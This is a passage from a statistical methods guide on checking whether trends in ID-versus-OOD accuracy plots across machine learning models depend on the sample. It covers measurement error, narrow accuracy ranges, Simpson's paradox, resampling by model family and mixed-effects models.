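Post-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, adds another source of variation. Ruan and colleagues left post-trained models out of their main analysis to avoid this, though they report similar results for a separate set that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that task data had a similar effect in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models as in base models. But these results come from models released by mid-2024, and Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and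 shared mistakes after instruction tuning. Researchers who mix base and post-trained models should therefore label the two groups and fit each separately.

Fine-tuning every model on the same task data helps when the training data are unknown, because it doesn't require knowing what each model has already seen. But it takes far more computation than testing alone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 hours of processor time on fine-tuning and about 400 on testing. It also requires access to the weights or a way to fine-tune on chosen data, which developers of closed models may not offer. A plot that includes models that can't be fine-tuned this way can show how their published scores relate, but it can't separate the effect of practice on similar tasks from a difference in ability.

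## Checking whether a reported trend depends on the sample

A reader can check how much a reported trend depends on the models in the plot without retraining them. The check requires each model's accuracy on both test sets, the sizes of those sets, and a rough record of how each model was trained.

1. Write down the inclusion rule, covering where the models came from, which checkpoint of each run the researchers kept, and what they left out. Shi and colleagues, for example, discarded models with less than 5% ImageNet accuracy.
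2. Colour the points by training data, and use a different symbol for each family of models that share pretrained weights or a developer's training recipe.
3. Fit a line to each group and another to all the models together. Compare their slopes, their intercepts and the typical distance of the points from each line.
4. Refit the pooled line several times, leaving out a different family each time.
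5. Add earlier checkpoints and weaker models, and connect the checkpoints of each run, because a trend within runs can disappear in a pooled plot, as it did when Teney and colleagues replotted the hospital data.
6. Use the line to predict the OOD accuracy of models that played no part in the fit.

### Measurement error

The standard error of a model's accuracy p on n test pictures is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 2,000 pictures, this is 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points. Dividing 0.0067 by 0.175, the height of the normal curve at Φ⁻¹(0.9), converts it to about 0.04 probit units. Miller and colleagues show this uncertainty with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval around each point, calculated from the exact binomial distribution.

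Suppose the models in a hypothetical plot have about 95% ID accuracy and 90% OOD accuracy, and scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 probit units. With 10,000 ID images, the ID measurement error is about 0.02 units. This error and the OOD error from 2,000 images would together produce a scatter of 0.044 units, even if the models all fell exactly on the line. Real differences between models would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.024 units.

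This calculation assumes that different models' errors are independent, but all the models label the same pictures. If the sample contains unusually hard pictures, all the accuracies fall together, which moves the line more than it scatters the points. For example, two models might each be 90% accurate, with only the first correct on 3% of the pictures and only the second correct on another 3%. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies on 2,000 pictures is then 0.55 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if their errors were independent.

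When every model's answer to every picture is available, a better approach is to resample the pictures with replacement, using the same draw for all the models, and refit the line each time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses the problem with a regression that includes an effect for each question, shared by all the models. Its comparison of six language models on MMLU-Pro shows that including these effects can change which ranking claims are credible. The method needs some care, because the first attempt at that analysis specified the shared effects wrongly.

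### The range of accuracies

Lecture notes on regression from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) show how R-squared depends on the spread of the sample. If the line has slope b, the ID accuracies have variance v, and the points scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, then

R² = b²v / (b²v + σ²).

This formula gives the fall in R-squared from 0.99 to 0.50 in the earlier example, where the scatter stayed at 0.05 probit units but the range of models narrowed. Near 90% OOD accuracy, models in both samples are typically about 0.9 percentage points from the line.

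The notes recommend reporting the mean squared error or, better, the error on new data. They also warn against comparing R-squared before and after transforming the outcome, so a higher R-squared on the probit scale is weak evidence that this scale is right.

Salaudeen and colleagues give a related lower bound on the correlation. Suppose a line with slope a predicts every model's probit ID accuracy from its probit OOD accuracy to within ε. The absolute correlation is then at least roughly 1 − ε/(|a|σ_Y), where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the probit OOD accuracies. With a = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.8 when σ_Y is 0.5, but 0 when σ_Y is 0.1. If OOD accuracy varies little across the sampled models, the correlation may therefore be weak even when a line fits every model closely.

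Researchers who study admissions tests can follow only the applicants who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* points out that many studies report the correlation among admitted applicants as if it applied to everyone who took the test, which can make a useful test look worthless. Plotting only the best classifiers can make ID accuracy look uninformative in the same way.

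A narrow sample also gives an unreliable slope. The standard error of the slope is about σ/(s√n), where s is the standard deviation of ID accuracy and n is now the number of models. With 50 models, and both σ and s equal to 0.05, the standard error is 0.14. The predicted OOD value for a model one probit unit below the average is then uncertain by 0.14 units, or about 5.6 percentage points near 50% accuracy.

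Measurement error in ID accuracy also flattens the line. It multiplies the slope by s²/(s² + e²), where s now describes the true accuracies and e is the measurement error. If s is 0.05 and e is 0.021, a true slope of 1 becomes about 0.85. Weaker models would then tend to fall below the extended line even if they followed the same relation as the others. An auditor who adds weaker models should therefore refit the line and look for a bend before calling those models exceptions.

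### Groups with different lines

Suppose a plot contains two equally large groups, each with slope b and a standard deviation of s in ID accuracy. Their mean ID accuracies differ by d, and the line for the group with higher ID accuracy is lower by g. The slope of the pooled line is then

b − gd / (4s² + d²).

With b = 1, s = 0.3 and d = 1, the pooled slope is 0.63 if g is 0.5, and −0.10 if g is 1.5. In the second case, the pooled line slopes slightly downward even though better models do better on the shifted data within each group. The first case is easier to miss because the pooled R-squared is still 0.88 if the models scatter around their own group's line by 0.05 units. But the typical distance from the pooled line is 0.14 units, nearly three times the distance from the group lines.

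The reversal in the second case is an example of Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that the paradox is more common than people think, and most likely when someone applies a conclusion about a population to its subgroups, or one about subgroups to individuals. *Simpson's paradox visualized* illustrates it with a scatter plot coloured by group, where the trend rises within each group but falls across the group midpoints. This kind of plot also works well for ID and OOD accuracy.

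A high R-squared doesn't rule out separate groups in real data either. Shi and colleagues fitted a single line to their CIFAR-10.2 results and got an R-squared of 0.981, yet the ImageNet models averaged nearly four points above the line and the CIFAR-10 models 1.65 points below it.

Refitting the trend with one model family left out at a time shows whether it depends mainly on one group. For example, a hypothetical sample might have 50 strong models in five families and ten weak models in a sixth. Each strong family averages 88.5% accuracy ID and 81.6% OOD, while the weak family averages 57.9% and 46.0%. Within each family, ID and OOD accuracy are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 probit units. A line fitted to the probit-transformed accuracies of all 60 models has a slope of 0.93 and an R-squared of 0.87, but both fall to zero when the weak family is left out.

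Pooling groups that have no internal correlation can produce a trend in either direction. In one simulation from *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, the correlation was zero within every group, and only two groups had means that differed from the rest. The pooled correlation ranged from −0.56 to 0.48, depending on those two means.

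### When the sign changes with the sample

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that the correlation between two tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of language models' scores, changed sign depending on which models were included. The tests were MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Their rank correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188 models with more detailed published scores.

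Sha and Zhao describe this as Simpson's paradox caused by model size, but the correlations still had opposite signs after adjusting for size, at 0.32 among the 3,502 models of known size and −0.625 in the subset. They acknowledge that selection or differences in training may also have contributed. Most of the models in the subset are large. Among the 111 with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.68. It would help to know the correlation among all the leaderboard's models of that size, not only the curated ones.

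Selecting models by overall performance could produce this kind of reversal. Suppose two normally distributed scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. If researchers keep only the top tenth of models by the sum of the two scores, the correlation among those models is about −0.33, because a model with one mediocre score is included only if its other score is excellent. Sha and Zhao say that their subset over-represents well-known models. If models became well known for high overall scores, this could explain part of the result, though nobody has tested it. A plot that includes only the models with the highest average of ID and OOD accuracy has the same problem.

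Other correlations on the leaderboard were much more stable. The correlation between BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro was 0.96 across all the models and stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subpopulations, which included the Qwen and Llama families and groups of different sizes.

### Resampling families

The usual confidence interval for a correlation treats every model as an independent observation. Salaudeen and colleagues use Fisher intervals, which are computed by converting the correlation r to atanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converting both results back. For a correlation of 0.8 among 100 models, the 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.86. If those models came from ten families and each family counted as one independent observation, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.95.

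Resampling by family avoids having to guess how many independent observations there are. The auditor draws as many families as the plot contains, with replacement, and includes all the models from each family drawn. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times, refits the line to each sample, and reports the middle 95% of the slopes. Drawing individual models instead would hide how much the result depends on which families the researchers included, because nearly every sample would contain some models from every large family.

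Whether a robustness gain is convincing can depend on whether the researcher resamples individual models or whole model families. Suppose 100 models trained on new data come from ten equally large families, and the researcher measures their average distance from an existing baseline. Family averages have a standard deviation of 0.10 probit units, and models within a family have a standard deviation of 0.05. Near 80% OOD accuracy, resampling individual models gives a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points around the average gain, while resampling families gives about ±1.8 points. For a one-point gain, the interval would exclude zero if the researcher resampled models but include it if they resampled families.

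Family resampling works poorly with very few families. With three, one draw in nine repeats a single family three times. Showing the three separate fits is then more informative than reporting an interval. An auditor may also need to try more than one definition of a family.

### Separate intercepts for families

A mixed-effects model offers another way to account for families. For model i in family j, a simple version is

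y_ij = a + u_j + bx_ij + e_ij,

where x and y are the probit ID and OOD accuracies. The terms a and b describe the overall line, u_j moves the line up or down for family j, and e_ij is the model's own deviation. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) explains that such models treat random effects, here the values of u_j, as a sample from a larger normally distributed population. This suits a question about families that are not yet in the plot.

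If u_j has standard deviation τ and e_ij has standard deviation σ, the estimate of u_j for a family with n models is the family's average deviation multiplied by nτ²/(nτ² + σ²). When τ equals σ, this factor is 0.5 for a family with one model and 0.9 for a family with nine. *DEPART* (2026), which analyses 7 language models on about 18 benchmarks and in 54 languages, uses random effects because they shrink estimates in this way. Its data involve hundreds of combinations of model, benchmark and language, and estimating each one freely would overfit.

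Linguists use the same method because related languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) compares a model that treats languages as independent with one that adds an effect for each language family. The second model fits far better. Its log Bayes factor over the first, which measures how strongly the data support one model over the other, is about 170.

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) fit a mixed-effects model with a separate intercept and slope for each family of language models. They tested whether larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between accuracy on questions in their original language and accuracy on English translations. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the interval for the change in the gap included zero. The open-weight models in the main results come from only nine named series, so the lack of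 a clear effect may partly reflect the small number of families.

Even with a separate intercept for each family, the estimated slope can mix the trend within families with the trend between them if families with higher ID accuracy also have lower lines. An auditor can separate the two trends by using each family's mean ID accuracy and each model's distance from that mean as two predictors. In the example with two groups, the slope within groups is 1, but the slope between them is 0.5 when g is 0.5 and −0.5 when g is 1.5. Two groups are too few to estimate how intercepts vary in general, so a plot with only two training sources needs a fixed intercept for each.

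### Predicting models outside the plot

A line that describes a general relation should predict new models reasonably well. To test this fairly, the auditor fixes the line before checking it against new models and holds back whole model families, because a random split would put closely related models on both sides. Shi and colleagues measured mean absolute error for models outside their fit, which is better than using R-squared because R-squared would again depend on the range of the new sample. The auditor can also check the average signed error, since errors that mostly have the same sign suggest that the new models follow a separate line.

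The same prediction error is more surprising for a model from a known family than for one from a new family. In the example with ten families, near 80% OOD accuracy, a new model from a known family should fall within about 2.7 points of that family's line 95% of the time. A model from a new family could differ from the overall line by about 6.1 points. A result four points above the relevant line would therefore be unusual for a known family but not for a new one.

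The table lists common signs of trouble in a plot, with a likely cause and a check for each.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low R-squared, but small distances from the line | Narrow range of ID accuracy | Add weaker models and report the typical distance in points |
| Scatter no larger than the measurement error | Small test set | Resample the pictures, or use a larger test set |
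| One group mostly above the pooled line and another below | Different training data | Fit each group separately and add a reference test for each source |
| Pooled slope unlike the slopes within groups | Groups differ in both mean accuracy and intercept | Separate the trends within and between groups |
| Slope changes when one family is left out | One family largely determines the line | Resample families and look for others with similar accuracy |
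| Very tight line from closely related models | Shared mistakes | Measure their similarity and test an unrelated family |
| Nearly vertical streak | Overlap between training and ID test data, or underspecification | Search for near-copies and train with more random seeds |
| Inverse correlation only among the leading models | Selection on overall score, or a feature that misleads under the shift | Restore the discarded models and plot checkpoints within each run |
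| Different slopes at low and high accuracy | A curved relation | Fit each part of the range separately |
| New models all on one side of the line | Extrapolation, or a difference in training data | Compare them with reference models of similar ID accuracy |
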